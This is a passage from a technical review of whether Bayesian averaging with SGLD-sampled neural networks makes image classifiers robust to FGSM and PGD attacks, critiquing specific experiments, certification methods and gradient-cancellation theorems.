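$$\nabla_\beta \log Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p(x, y \mid \beta)}\big[\nabla_\beta f_\beta(x)_y\big],$$

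an average over images drawn from the model. A common way to draw them is to run SGLD on the pixels. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* replaces these draws with images that PGD produces. That change concerns how to sample images, so it has no bearing on whether averaging over sampled weights makes a classifier more robust.

### Separating the sources of the gain

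In his thesis, Gallego Alcalá repeats the digit experiment without the two loss terms that compare an image with its attacked version. Neither the preprint nor the thesis plots the curves of networks trained with and without these terms together, which would have shown how much the terms contribute. In the 2024 journal version, Gallego and colleagues still recommend a defence during training for large-scale problems.

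The three curves do separate one part of the gain. The difference between the undefended and the adversarially trained network shows what attacked training data can do for a point estimate. The step from adversarial training to ARA training is harder to interpret, because it changes several things together:

- the training attacks vary in strength and direction,
- the weight updates include noise, and in the thesis also a prior,
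- the defender averages the predictions of several posterior samples,
- the 2020 loss adds the terms for scores and densities.

Any of these could explain the improvement over adversarial training. As with the spam filters, the accuracy of a single posterior sample would have shown how much averaging contributed.

The adversarially trained baseline may also have been weak. Gallego Alcalá uses FGSM as his example when explaining how adversarial training fits into his framework. If the baseline also trained on FGSM images, a poor result under PGD would be expected, since Kurakin and colleagues had already found that networks trained on one-step attacks can fail badly under many-step ones. Mądry and colleagues had set the standard of training on PGD images in 2017.

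The baseline is also handicapped by its small size. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images correctly, because the boundary between the classes has to be more complicated. The baseline has only 50 hidden units, which is very few for this purpose, while an average of $K$ such networks has $50K$ in total. The group does not state $K$ for the digit experiment, but the five samples it used for spam would give 250. A fair comparison would also give the adversarially trained point estimate 250 hidden units. If that closed the gap between the curves, the benefit would have come from a larger model and not from Bayesian inference.

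It is also doubtful whether five passes are enough to sample the posterior. Welling and Teh's threshold gives a rough check. With the correct scaling, a learning rate of 0.01 corresponds to an SGLD step of $\eta = 0.01/50{,}000$, and the injected noise dominates the noise from random batches only when

$$\frac{\eta N^2 \lambda}{2n} = \frac{0.01 \times 50{,}000}{2 \times 32}\,\lambda \approx 7.8\,\lambda \ll 1.$$

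The gradient variance $\lambda$ therefore has to be well below 0.13, but early in training it will usually be larger. When it is, that part of the run is ordinary optimisation, and the particles it produces may be closer to separately trained networks than to draws from a posterior. They may still be useful as an ensemble, although the twelve-network ensemble of Goodfellow and colleagues resisted FGSM poorly.

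### A worst case inside the likelihood

The group's simulated attacks are random and imperfect, so they leave it unclear which distribution the particles sample. Wicker and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, start from the other end and write the worst attack into the model. In its simplest form, such a robust likelihood replaces the probability of the true class at $x$ with the lowest probability anywhere in the permitted region:

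$$p_{\text{rob}}(y \mid x, \beta) = \min_{|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon} p(y \mid x', \beta).$$

This is the factor that the group's attacked images would contribute over the training examples if the attack always found the worst permitted input. Because the model now includes the worst case, the density over the weights no longer depends on which attack the training code finds, and a defender can combine that density with standard methods for approximating a posterior.

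The minimum is too hard to compute exactly for a network of realistic size, so training needs an approximation. PGD may miss the worst input, which makes the network look safer than it is. Wicker and colleagues use methods that bound the minimum from below, so any error makes the network look less safe than it is. If the true class still ranks first at the lower bound, the bound certifies that no permitted change can alter the decision.

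The simplest such method follows a range of values through the network. Take an input $(0.6, 0.3)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two hidden units,

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.4), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 0.9),$$

with the score $s = 3h_1 - 4h_2$, where a positive score is correct. Over the permitted inputs, $h_1$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least $3 \times 0.2 - 4 \times 0.2 = -0.2$. Since this is negative, the method cannot certify the input.

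In fact the input is safe. The hidden unit $h_1$ reaches its minimum at $(0.5, 0.4)$, where $h_2$ is 0, and $h_2$ reaches its maximum at $(0.7, 0.4)$, where $h_1$ is 0.6. No single input produces both extremes, and the true minimum of the score is 0.6. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the ranges are narrower and the lower bound is 0.65, so the method certifies the input.

In a large network, the ranges widen quickly. A hidden unit with 784 inputs and weights of size 0.04 turns an uncertainty of 0.1 per pixel into one of about 3.1, and the next layer widens it again. Training on the bound counteracts this because gradient descent then shrinks the weights that make the ranges wide. This makes the network easier to certify but somewhat less flexible, which can reduce its accuracy on clean images.

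Certificates also combine well with averaging. The worst input for the average is at least as hard to find as the worst input for each sample separately, and

$$\min_{x'} \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p(y \mid x', \beta_k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \min_{x'} p(y \mid x', \beta_k).$$

Suppose five posterior samples have lower bounds of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 on the probability of the true class. The mean of these bounds is 0.64, so the true class keeps more than half of the averaged probability under any permitted change. The average is therefore certified, even though the sample with the bound of 0.2 is not. The bound also holds for attacks on the average itself, whichever gradient the attacker follows.

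With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, Wicker and colleagues certified up to 75% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on FashionMNIST, which has small grey images of clothing instead of digits. On CIFAR-10, which has colour photographs in ten classes, they certified 50% at a limit of 1/255, about 25 times smaller. Some of the uncertified photographs may be safe, as in the example with two hidden units, while others are misclassified or have a nearby input that the network misclassifies.

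These percentages cannot be compared directly with the Madrid group's curves. Accuracy measured under FGSM or PGD is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it, while certified accuracy is a lower limit. A network that scores 90% under PGD may therefore be less robust than one with a certified accuracy of 75%. Determining how much the posterior contributed to the certified figures would require a comparison with a point estimate trained on the same lower bound.

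### Adding a Bayesian part after training

Sampling all the weights of a large network is slow, and a defender may be unable to retrain her classifier. In *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers*, Wang and colleagues (2022) leave the trained classifier unchanged and sample only a small Bayesian part that they add to it. Their classifiers recognise activities such as walking or waving from the positions of a person's joints over time. As in the group's 2020 preprint, they treat the classifier as an energy-based model and train on attacked inputs.

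A general way to write such a design is

$$f(x) = g(x) + r_\theta(\phi(x)),$$

where $g(x)$ is the vector of scores from the original classifier, $\phi(x)$ is the list of features it computes just before those scores, and $r_\theta$ is a small correction with its own weights $\theta$. Only $\theta$ has a posterior. The defender draws several samples of it, using clean and attacked data, and averages the resulting predictions.

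If the original classifier has ten million weights and the correction has 50,000, storing the classifier with five posterior samples of the correction takes 10.25 million numbers, compared with 50 million for five complete networks. The original classifier processes each input only once, because all the samples use the same features. Sampling 50,000 weights is also easier than sampling ten million, so the samples are more likely to resemble the posterior.

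If the correction is a single linear layer, the posterior given a fixed set of training inputs has just one peak, and SGLD can sample it fairly reliably. But averaging helps least in this case, because with two classes and a roughly symmetric posterior, the average over a linear layer makes the same decisions as the mean weights. This result doesn't apply to a correction with its own hidden layer, but the posterior is then harder to sample.

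The shared features are a more serious limitation. An attacker reaches every sample of the correction through the same function $\phi$, and by the chain rule

$$\nabla_x\, r_\theta(\phi(x)) = J_\phi(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_\phi r_\theta,$$

where $J_\phi(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input. The samples differ only in the right-hand factor. If a small change to a walking sequence gives it nearly the same features as a running sequence, every sample will see running, and no amount of averaging can restore the difference. The correction can teach the classifier to rely less on fragile features, but it cannot supply robust features that the original classifier never learned.

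This may be an acceptable trade-off for a defender who mainly wants to protect a deployed classifier with little compute. Comparing the average with a single correction trained on the same attacked data also takes far less compute here than with complete networks.

### Adversarial training without a posterior

Research on point estimates has meanwhile moved from digits to colour photographs, and from single attacks to standardised sets of attacks. *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training and Purification Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2023) combines adversarial training with purification, which tries to remove an attacker's changes before the classifier sees the input. Its purifier was originally a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate plausible versions of an input given extra information. On CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, the combination was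 more accurate under standardised attacks than the best earlier methods that used only one of the two techniques.

Like purification, the Madrid group's own AB-ACRA method tries to recover the original input, but its trial-and-error search is infeasible for images. The generative network used in purification learns during training what plausible images look like, so it can propose a reconstruction directly. It does not need a model of the attacker's aims, but it also does not provide the probabilities that AB-ACRA assigns to different possible originals.

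The digit experiment is too small to rank ARA training against such methods. Its network has 50 hidden units, its images are among the easiest in the field, and it tests two gradient attacks at modest strength. ARA training could in principle use the same large networks and training attacks as a modern point estimate and differ only in using posterior samples. That comparison would also have to account for computation, because a defender with enough to train five networks could instead use it for one larger network or stronger training attacks.

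## Image classifiers sampled with SGLD on clean data only

The Madrid group's defence combines simulated attacks, noisy training and averaging, so its results cannot isolate the effect of averaging. Other researchers have trained networks with SGLD on unaltered images only, averaged the predictions of the posterior samples and then attacked the resulting ensemble. If such an ensemble resists attacks better than a point estimate, training on attacked images cannot be the reason, but the prior and the injected noise still could be.

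### A million updates on small networks

Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020) report the most favourable results in *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*. They used small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters to every part of an image. Judging by the architectures, the networks had about 30,000 weights for the MNIST digits and 185,000 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran SGLD for a million iterations with a fixed step size and, after burn-in, kept every 100th set of weights as a posterior sample, which gives up to about 10,000 samples per dataset. Unlike the update printed in Gallego Alcalá's thesis, theirs includes the factor $N/n$, which gives the data their proper weight against the prior.

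They attacked the ensembles with FGSM and 40-step PGD, allowing changes of 0.05 to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.005 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10. They measured the success rate, which is the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong, counting only images that every model had classified correctly before the attack. The SGLD ensembles were significantly more robust than a point estimate trained with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. Larger ensembles were more robust than smaller ones and more accurate on clean images.

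Comparing ensembles of different sizes gives better evidence that averaging helps than comparing an ensemble with the point estimate. The point estimate was trained with a different optimiser and possibly different regularisation, since Vadera and colleagues describe it only as standard training. Ensembles of different sizes share the same prior and noise. But if the smaller ensembles consisted of the earliest samples, the larger ones would also contain networks that had trained for longer, which could explain some of the difference.

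The PGD attack was coarse at its smallest perturbation limits. On MNIST, each step moved a pixel by 0.05, which is the full distance allowed at a limit of 0.05. If the attack started at the original image, a pixel could only keep its value or move to either end of its allowed range. At a limit of 0.3, six steps reach the edge and 34 remain to refine the result, so the search is much better.

### The gradient of an averaged prediction

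A more serious problem is that both attacks used the plain mean of the ensemble members' loss gradients. Vadera and colleagues write that this follows directly from the definition of the predictive average, but it doesn't, because the logarithm of a mean differs from the mean of the logarithms.

An attack on the average weights each member by the probability it gives the true class. Let $p_k$ be that probability for member $k$, and let $L_k = -\log p_k$ be its loss. Since $\nabla_x p_k = -p_k \nabla_x L_k$, the loss of the predictive average has the gradient

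$$\nabla_x\Big(-\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) = -\frac{\sum_k \nabla_x p_k}{\sum_j p_j} = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}\, \nabla_x L_k.$$

The plain mean weights every member by $1/K$, so it raises the average of the losses instead. That average can become very large even when the ensemble classifies the image correctly. If four members give the true class a probability of 0.9 and a fifth gives it 0.001, the mean loss is 1.47, but the averaged probability is 0.72.

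Weighting the members' gradients wrongly can misdirect an attack. Suppose three logistic classifiers give the true class probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.537, and raising a certain feature by 1 changes their scores for that class by 2, −1 and −1. A logistic classifier's loss gradient is proportional to $1 - p_k$, so the member that is already wrong has by far the steepest loss and dominates the plain mean of the gradients. An attacker who follows that mean lowers the feature. Lowering it by 0.5 raises the averaged probability to 0.578, which makes the ensemble more confident in the right answer. The correct gradient has the opposite sign, and raising the feature by 0.5 reduces the average to 0.486, so the ensemble misclassifies the input.

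The two gradients are nearly the same when all members agree. If every member gives a clean image a probability between 0.9 and 0.99, the weights differ by at most a tenth. FGSM computes its gradient only at the clean image, so the error should rarely matter much for FGSM. PGD continues after some members have changed their answers, and much of each step then goes toward fooling members that are already wrong. The reported success rates for PGD may therefore be too low, which would make the ensembles look more robust than they are. Larger ensembles probably contain more varied networks and so have more uneven weights. If so, the error could also explain some of the apparent benefit of size.

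Vadera and colleagues did not compare the two gradients, so the size of the effect is unknown. The correct gradient would not give a stronger attack on every image, because PGD is a local search. But Feng, Rudner and colleagues note in *Attacking Bayes* (2024) that the plain mean of the gradients gives a weaker attack when the loss is convex, as it is here. Their own attacks on the averaged prediction broke Bayesian networks fitted by several other methods.

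Vadera and colleagues justify the plain mean by its low memory use. An attacker can load one network at a time, add its gradient to a running total and discard the network. The attacker can even regenerate each network by rerunning SGLD from a starting point and a random seed. Computing the correct gradient also avoids storing all the networks, because it needs only two running totals, $\sum_k \nabla_x p_k$ and $\sum_k p_k$. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they need only the first total.

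### Distilling the ensemble into one network

Running thousands of networks for every prediction is impractical, so Vadera and colleagues also tested Bayesian Dark Knowledge, which Balan and colleagues introduced in 2015. The method uses distillation, training a single student network to reproduce the whole ensemble's predictions. After each SGLD step, the student takes one training step towards the current sample's predictions on training images with a little Gaussian noise added.

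The student never sees the average, but it approaches the average anyway. Let $q$ be the student's prediction for some image. Its mean mismatch with the $K$ samples, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, q) = -\sum_y \bar p(y) \log q(y) + \text{constant}, \qquad \bar p(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(y),$$

where $p_k(y)$ is now sample $k$'s probability for class $y$. This is smallest when $q = \bar p$, the predictive average. A sufficiently flexible student would match the average on every image it trained on.

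However, the students were only marginally more robust to attack than the point estimate. They became more robust as the noise on their training images increased, but their accuracy on clean images fell. Vadera and colleagues conclude that the students fail to copy the ensemble's behaviour away from the training data. This is plausible, because random noise seldom resembles an adversarial change.

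Another possible explanation is the way the networks were attacked. The student is a single network, so the attacker could use its exact gradient, but the attack on the ensemble used the wrong weights. If the ensemble seemed robust partly because of those wrong weights, the student could not have inherited that part of its robustness. Vadera and colleagues do not report testing the ensemble on images made to fool the student. Such a test would help to decide between the two explanations, since the student is trained to imitate the ensemble's average and is therefore a natural substitute for it in an attack.

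### Ten passes and no resistance

Palacci and Hess (2018), in *Scalable Natural Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Practice*, found no protection. They compared ordinary training with several Langevin methods, tuning each Langevin method with at most five times the computation of ordinary training. The table shows each method's accuracy on clean digits and on digits altered by FGSM.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
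|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 96.0% | 2.9% |
| The same with a fixed learning rate | 96.5% | 2.0% |
| SGLD | 97.2% | 1.8% |
| SGLD with noise scaled separately for each weight | 97.1% | 1.9% |
| SGLD with noise scaled by an estimate of curvature | 97.0% | 2.0% |

Every method did worse under attack than random guessing, which would score about 10%. SGLD did slightly worse than the point estimate. The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

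| | Vadera and colleagues | Palacci and Hess |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional filters (MNIST) | 10 and 20 | 32 and 64 |
| Units in the dense hidden layer | 80 | 1,024 |
| SGLD updates | 1,000,000 | about 1,170 |
| Step size | fixed | falling, chosen by grid search |
| Posterior samples | up to about 10,000 | not stated |
| Attack | FGSM and PGD, 0.05 to 0.3 per pixel | FGSM, strength not stated |
| Gradient | plain mean over members | not stated |

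The experiments differ most obviously in length. Palacci and Hess trained for ten passes in batches of 512, roughly a thousandth of the updates in the other experiment. Their diagnostics showed that the chains explored the posterior poorly, and almost none of the weights had settled into a stable distribution. If the stored networks barely differed, averaging them could not have changed much. The networks also seem to have trained badly, since 96% or 97% accuracy is low for a convolutional network on MNIST. Gallego Alcalá reports 99% for a much smaller network without convolutions.

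Palacci and Hess's sampler has further flaws as printed. The noise variance equals the step size but should be twice that, so an otherwise perfect chain would sample the square of the posterior, which is narrower. To find out whether rescaling the noise or the gradient helps, they rescaled only the noise in the last two rows of the table. The resulting chain no longer samples the posterior.

The attack may also have been too strong for any of the methods. Goodfellow and colleagues' undefended digit network classified 10.6% of its FGSM inputs correctly, compared with 2.9% here. A very strong attack can hide a benefit that would appear under a weaker one, and Palacci and Hess report only one accuracy figure per method.

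Palacci and Hess ran other tests relevant to the claim that Bayesian training regularises a classifier. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 5,000, where a regulariser should help most, and the Langevin methods did worse than ordinary training. They suspect that the noise disrupted the early phase of training and left the weights near a poor solution. The Langevin methods did help with images of letters, which a digit classifier should be unsure about. Only ordinary training gave very confident predictions for them. Lower confidence on unfamiliar images therefore does not guarantee resistance to FGSM.

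### Detecting an attack by disagreement

An ensemble could also be useful without classifying attacked images correctly, if its members disagreed about them. Wang, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, tested this with 1,000 posterior samples of a digit network that had one hidden layer of 100 units. For each image they computed

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|\mathbf{p}_k\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbf{p}_k\Big\|^2,$$

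where $\mathbf{p}_k$ is the list of class probabilities from sample $k$. If two samples give a pair of classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), then $U = 0.82 - 0.5 = 0.32$. If they agree exactly, $U = 0$.

The attacker knew the architecture and one posterior sample, and used that sample to compute 6,000 altered images. With SGLD samples, a randomly chosen attacked image had a higher $U$ than a randomly chosen test image about 84% of the time for FGSM and 85% for PGD, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures measure detection, so they cannot be compared with accuracy under attack.

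Attacking one sample also favours a detector based on disagreement. The attacker pushes the image across that sample's decision boundary without targeting the other 999, so the samples will probably disagree. If the attack made all the samples give the same wrong answer, $U$ would be close to zero and the image would look normal. Wang and colleagues did not try such an attack. They acknowledge that researchers had tested earlier detectors poorly and call for harder datasets and attacks designed to evade the detector.

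They were mainly interested in storage. Distillation into one student discards the individual samples, so it would be useless for measuring disagreement. They instead trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into complete sets of weights that imitate the SGLD samples, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the imitations from the samples. The defender can then discard the samples and generate new sets of weights on demand.

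The generated networks classified clean digits about as well as the SGLD samples, with 97.8% accuracy compared with 97.9%. However, detection of FGSM images computed against an SGLD sample fell from 84% to 76%. Much like the distilled student, the generated networks stayed accurate on clean images but lost some of the variation that reveals an attack.

The generator also saves less storage than it might seem to. To produce the digit network's 79,510 weights, a generator whose last layer takes 100 inputs needs about 8 million parameters, as many as 101 stored networks contain. If that layer is linear, as is usual, every set of weights it generates is a constant vector plus a combination of the same 100 fixed vectors, a restriction that the SGLD samples don't have.

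Averaging did not improve accuracy on clean images. The same small network scored 98.1% after ordinary training with a tuned L2 penalty, slightly more than the average of 200 SGLD samples. A larger network scored 98.1% with ordinary training and 98.0% with averaging. The Madrid group suggested that Bayesian averaging might improve accuracy in the spam experiments. These image results are a useful comparison because the point estimate was tuned and neither method trained on attacked data.

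### Samplers with repulsion and momentum

If similar samples are the problem, a defender can force them apart. Gallego and Rios Insua (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient MCMC with Repulsive Forces*, run $K$ chains in parallel and add a term that pushes nearby chains away from each other. With $g$ for the gradient of the log posterior, particle $i$ moves by

$$\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_j k_{ij}\Big[g(\beta_j) + \frac{2}{h}(\beta_i - \beta_j)\Big] + \xi_i, \qquad k_{ij} = e^{-\|\beta_i - \beta_j\|^2/h}.$$

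The first term in the brackets shares gradients between neighbours, and the second is the repulsion. The printed update gives the repulsion the opposite sign, which would pull the particles together, but this looks like a mistake. The noise $\xi_i$ is similar for particles that are close together. With two particles, one weight and $h = 1$, the repulsion is $0.39\eta$ at a distance of 0.5 and less than $0.001\eta$ at a distance of 3. Distant particles therefore follow ordinary SGLD.

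Without the noise, this is Stein variational gradient descent, an existing optimisation method that spreads its particles too narrowly. In a test with six particles on a two-dimensional Gaussian with a true standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the version without noise estimated standard deviations of 0.70 and 0.74. The noisy version estimated 0.90 and 0.87.

Repulsion helped on distributions with known answers. For a mixture of two exponential distributions, it reduced the error in the estimated mean from 0.39 to 0.14. For a grid of nine Gaussian peaks, 2 units apart, the error fell only from 1.42 to 1.19, so the particles were still spread very unevenly among the peaks. On six small regression datasets, neural networks were as accurate with repulsion as with plain SGLD, or slightly more accurate.

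In his thesis, Gallego Alcalá tested these samplers against FGSM on a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. He compared plain SGLD, SGLD with repulsion, and a version that adds momentum and Adam's separate step size for each weight. The momentum version was clearly more accurate at low attack strengths. As the strength increased, the samplers' accuracy fell to similar levels.

The result is disappointing for the samplers because the gain did not last even under transferred attacks, which usually do less harm than attacks on the ensemble's average prediction. Gallego Alcalá computed the altered images once, against a separate network with the same architecture, and then tested each ensemble on them. The comparison also includes no point estimate, so it can rank the samplers but not measure what averaging adds.

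The repulsion may have had little effect in a network of this size. The network has about 2.8 million weights, so if two particles differ by only 0.01 in each weight, their squared distance is 280. With $h = 1$, the repulsion between them would be practically zero. The constant $h$ has to grow with the network for the particles to interact.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *An Adaptive Empirical Bayesian Method for Sparse Deep Learning*, also report better resistance to attacks with a Langevin-type sampler. Their method adds a prior that pushes many weights towards zero, and it adjusts that prior during training, so the improvement may not come from sampling.

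### How many independent networks an ensemble contains

The number of stored networks says little about the quality of an ensemble, because successive samples from one chain are correlated. For a weight with a Gaussian posterior of standard deviation $s$, each SGLD step keeps a fraction $1 - \eta/s^2$ of the distance from the mean. Samples $t$ steps apart therefore have a correlation of about $\rho = e^{-\eta t/s^2}$, and $K$ equally spaced samples estimate the mean about as well as

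$$K\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. This number is the effective sample size.

The MNIST settings of Vadera and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many independent samples SGLD produces. They multiplied the gradient by half their step size of 0.000004, so $\eta = 0.000002$, and stored a sample every 100 steps. If the data determine a weight to within $s = 0.01$, the correlation between neighbouring samples is 0.14, and 10,000 samples are equivalent to about 7,600 independent ones. If the data do not constrain a weight, it keeps its prior variance of 0.1, so the correlation is 0.998 and 10,000 samples are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

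The unconstrained directions may be the most important for robustness. Moving the weights along them hardly changes predictions on training images, but it can change predictions on altered images that look unlike anything in the training set. An ensemble that explores these directions only ten times in a million steps is much less varied than its size suggests. Real posteriors aren't Gaussian, so the exact number means little, but the contrast between constrained and unconstrained weights should remain.

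Larger steps would reduce the correlation, but they introduce other errors. In the Gaussian model the chain becomes unstable when $\eta$ exceeds $2s^2$, so the most tightly determined weight limits the step size for all the others. Gradually shrinking the steps to zero avoids the bias of a fixed step, but the chain then moves more and more slowly. Vadera and colleagues used a fixed step. Wang and colleagues did too, and found that it performed better in their experiments.

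In *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025) present SA-SGLD, a sampler that takes short steps where recent gradients have been large and long steps where they have been small. Without a correction, this would distort the results, because the chain records more samples in regions where its steps are short. In their theory, they correct for this by weighting each sample by the length of its step, and they prove that the remaining error in long-run averages is at most proportional to the base step size.

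Rajpal and colleagues tested the sampler on MNIST with a fully connected network, storing 1,000 sets of weights over 200 passes and discarding those from the first 100 passes. With a Gaussian prior, plain SGLD scored 95.23% and SA-SGLD 95.25%. With a horseshoe prior, which favours many weights near zero and a few large ones, they scored 98.03% and 98.12%. Changing the prior raised accuracy by about 2.8 percentage points, while SA-SGLD's better step sizes added less than 0.1. At large step sizes plain SGLD diverged and SA-SGLD did not, which makes SA-SGLD easier to tune. Neither sampler was tested under attack. But because the prior had such a large effect, experiments that compare an SGLD ensemble with a point estimate trained under a different penalty could mistake the effect of the penalty for the effect of sampling.

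A chain can also stay near one peak of the posterior and miss the others. To look for several peaks, Wang and colleagues fitted mixtures of Gaussians to 2,000 of their samples and drew new networks from the mixtures. Networks from a single Gaussian were poor at recognising unfamiliar images, but those from a mixture of 60 Gaussians retained 99.3% of the original samples' performance on that task. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the posterior has several peaks.

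But the fitted Gaussians ignored correlations between weights, so it would also take many of them to fit a single long, slanted peak, or samples from a chain that was still drifting. Burn-in lasted 500 updates, or one pass through the data. At the usual interval of 20 updates, collecting 2,000 samples would take 80 more passes, during which the network could keep improving.

Even samples from separate peaks may make the same predictions. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes, so a network with 100 hidden units has $100!$ equivalent versions of every solution. An ensemble could therefore contain samples from many peaks and be no harder to attack than one network. A direct check would compare the members' gradients and their predictions on attacked images, because an attack on the average succeeds most easily when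 the same change to the image harms every member's prediction.

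## The proof that gradients cancel across the posterior

The strongest theoretical argument for averaging is that the ensemble members' loss gradients can point in conflicting directions and add up to zero. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argue that the gradients cancel exactly in an ideal Bayesian network, so FGSM, PGD and similar attacks would have no direction to follow.

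### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns the data manifold $\mathcal{M}$, the set of inputs that the source of the data can produce. Very few of the possible 784-pixel images look like digits, so digit images probably occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all images. For almost every input $x$ on this surface, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[\nabla_x L(\beta, x, y)\big] = 0.$$

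It makes the following assumptions:

- The network is wide enough to represent any smooth function.
- The training data are unlimited and training has converged, so every network in the posterior has zero loss on $\mathcal{M}$.
- The prior is uninformative, so networks that fit the data equally well are equally probable.
- The defender averages over the exact posterior.
- The surface $\mathcal{M}$ is smooth almost everywhere.

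The proof splits the gradient into a part along the surface $\mathcal{M}$ and a part perpendicular to it. If a network has zero loss everywhere on $\mathcal{M}$, the part along $\mathcal{M}$ is zero. If $\mathcal{M}$ also filled the input space around $x$, there would be no perpendicular part, and gradient attacks would fail even against a single network. In this limit, a network can therefore be vulnerable only where the data have fewer dimensions than the input space.

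The part of the gradient perpendicular to the data surface $\mathcal{M}$ can have any size, because no training example lies off the surface. Carbone and colleagues show that for every network with perpendicular gradient $v$, another network makes the same predictions on $\mathcal{M}$ and has perpendicular gradient $-v$. They construct it by adding a function that is zero on $\mathcal{M}$ and has perpendicular gradient $-2v$ there. Both networks fit the data equally well, so the posterior gives them equal weight and their perpendicular gradients cancel in the average.

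A model with two features shows the effect. Suppose the second feature is zero in all training data, and the classifier's score for the true class is $2x_1 + c\,x_2$. The data don't constrain $c$, so its posterior equals its prior, which is symmetric about zero. At the input $(1, 0)$, the score is 2 and the probability is 0.88 for every $c$. A sample with $c = 3$ has the loss gradient $(-0.24, -0.36)$, and a sample with $c = -3$ has $(-0.24, 0.36)$. The second component cancels in their mean, $(-0.24, 0)$. The first would shrink towards zero if the classifier fitted the data perfectly.

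The proof assumes zero loss but does not address the fact that every network's loss gradient would then vanish without any averaging. The loss $-\log p$ is never negative, so an input with exactly zero loss is at a minimum, where the gradient of a smooth function is zero. Real networks have a small positive loss, and FGSM can still follow the sign of their small gradients. The symmetry is therefore more informative about the gradient of the score, which can be large even when the loss is almost zero.

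The averaging step also has a gap. Proving that each network has a mirror image doesn't prove that the posterior gives equal probability to networks with opposite gradients. The same six researchers later wrote that their first paper had only conjectured the zero average, and they proved it for a narrower case.

### The Gaussian process version

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives the proof, which relies on a known result about very wide networks. If every weight has an independent normal prior, scaled to the width of its layer, the network's output approaches a Gaussian process as the width grows. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel $K(x, x')$ is the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$.

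For ordinary fully connected networks, the kernel depends only on the products $x \cdot x$, $x \cdot x'$ and $x' \cdot x'$. Suppose the data lie in a linear subspace, and let $v$ be a direction perpendicular to it. For any two inputs in the subspace, the slope of the kernel in this direction is

$$v \cdot \nabla_x K(x, x') = 2(v \cdot x)\,\partial_1 K + (v \cdot x')\,\partial_2 K = 0,$$

where $\partial_1$ and $\partial_2$ are the derivatives with respect to the first two products. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the kernels $K(x, x_i)$ at the training inputs $x_i$, so it has no perpendicular slope either.

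The same formula explains why the individual networks keep their gradients. It is also the prior covariance between the perpendicular slope at $x$ and the function's value at $x'$. Since this covariance is zero and the variables are jointly Gaussian, the training data give no information about the slope, so its posterior is the same as its prior, with a mean of zero and undiminished variance. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the robustness exists only in expectation.

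For classification, they prove that the mean slope of the score is zero. The independence gives a slightly stronger result. If $z$ is the score at $x$ and $\partial_v z$ its perpendicular slope, the slope of the averaged probability is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(z)\,\partial_v z] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(z)]\;\mathbb{E}[\partial_v z] = 0.$$

In this limit, then, an attacker who weights the members' gradients correctly also finds no perpendicular direction to follow.

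This version doesn't need unlimited data or zero loss, but it requires the data to lie in a flat subspace rather than on a curved surface. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved surfaces, because for many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction. The theorem doesn't cancel the gradient along the subspace, so an attacker can still use it to push an input towards another class. The theorem also applies only at points in the subspace, whereas PGD often starts from a random point nearby, where the gradient perpendicular to the subspace may not be zero.

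### Gal and Smith's two conditions

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) makes an earlier argument that does not use gradients. It gives two conditions that together rule out confident mistakes.

The proof's first condition is that the classifier fits every training example perfectly and ignores every transformation that leaves the label unchanged. If the classes are two concentric spheres, for example, a classifier that ignores rotation needs only one training point from each sphere, because every other point on the sphere is a rotated copy of that one.

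The second condition is that the posterior samples disagree about any input far from the training examples and their transformed copies. Gal and Smith measure disagreement by the mutual information between the weights and the label,

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a prediction and $\bar p$ is the predictive average. If half the samples give a class a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the average is 0.5 and $I$ is 0.64. If all of them give 0.5, the average is the same but $I$ is zero, because the samples agree that the input is ambiguous.

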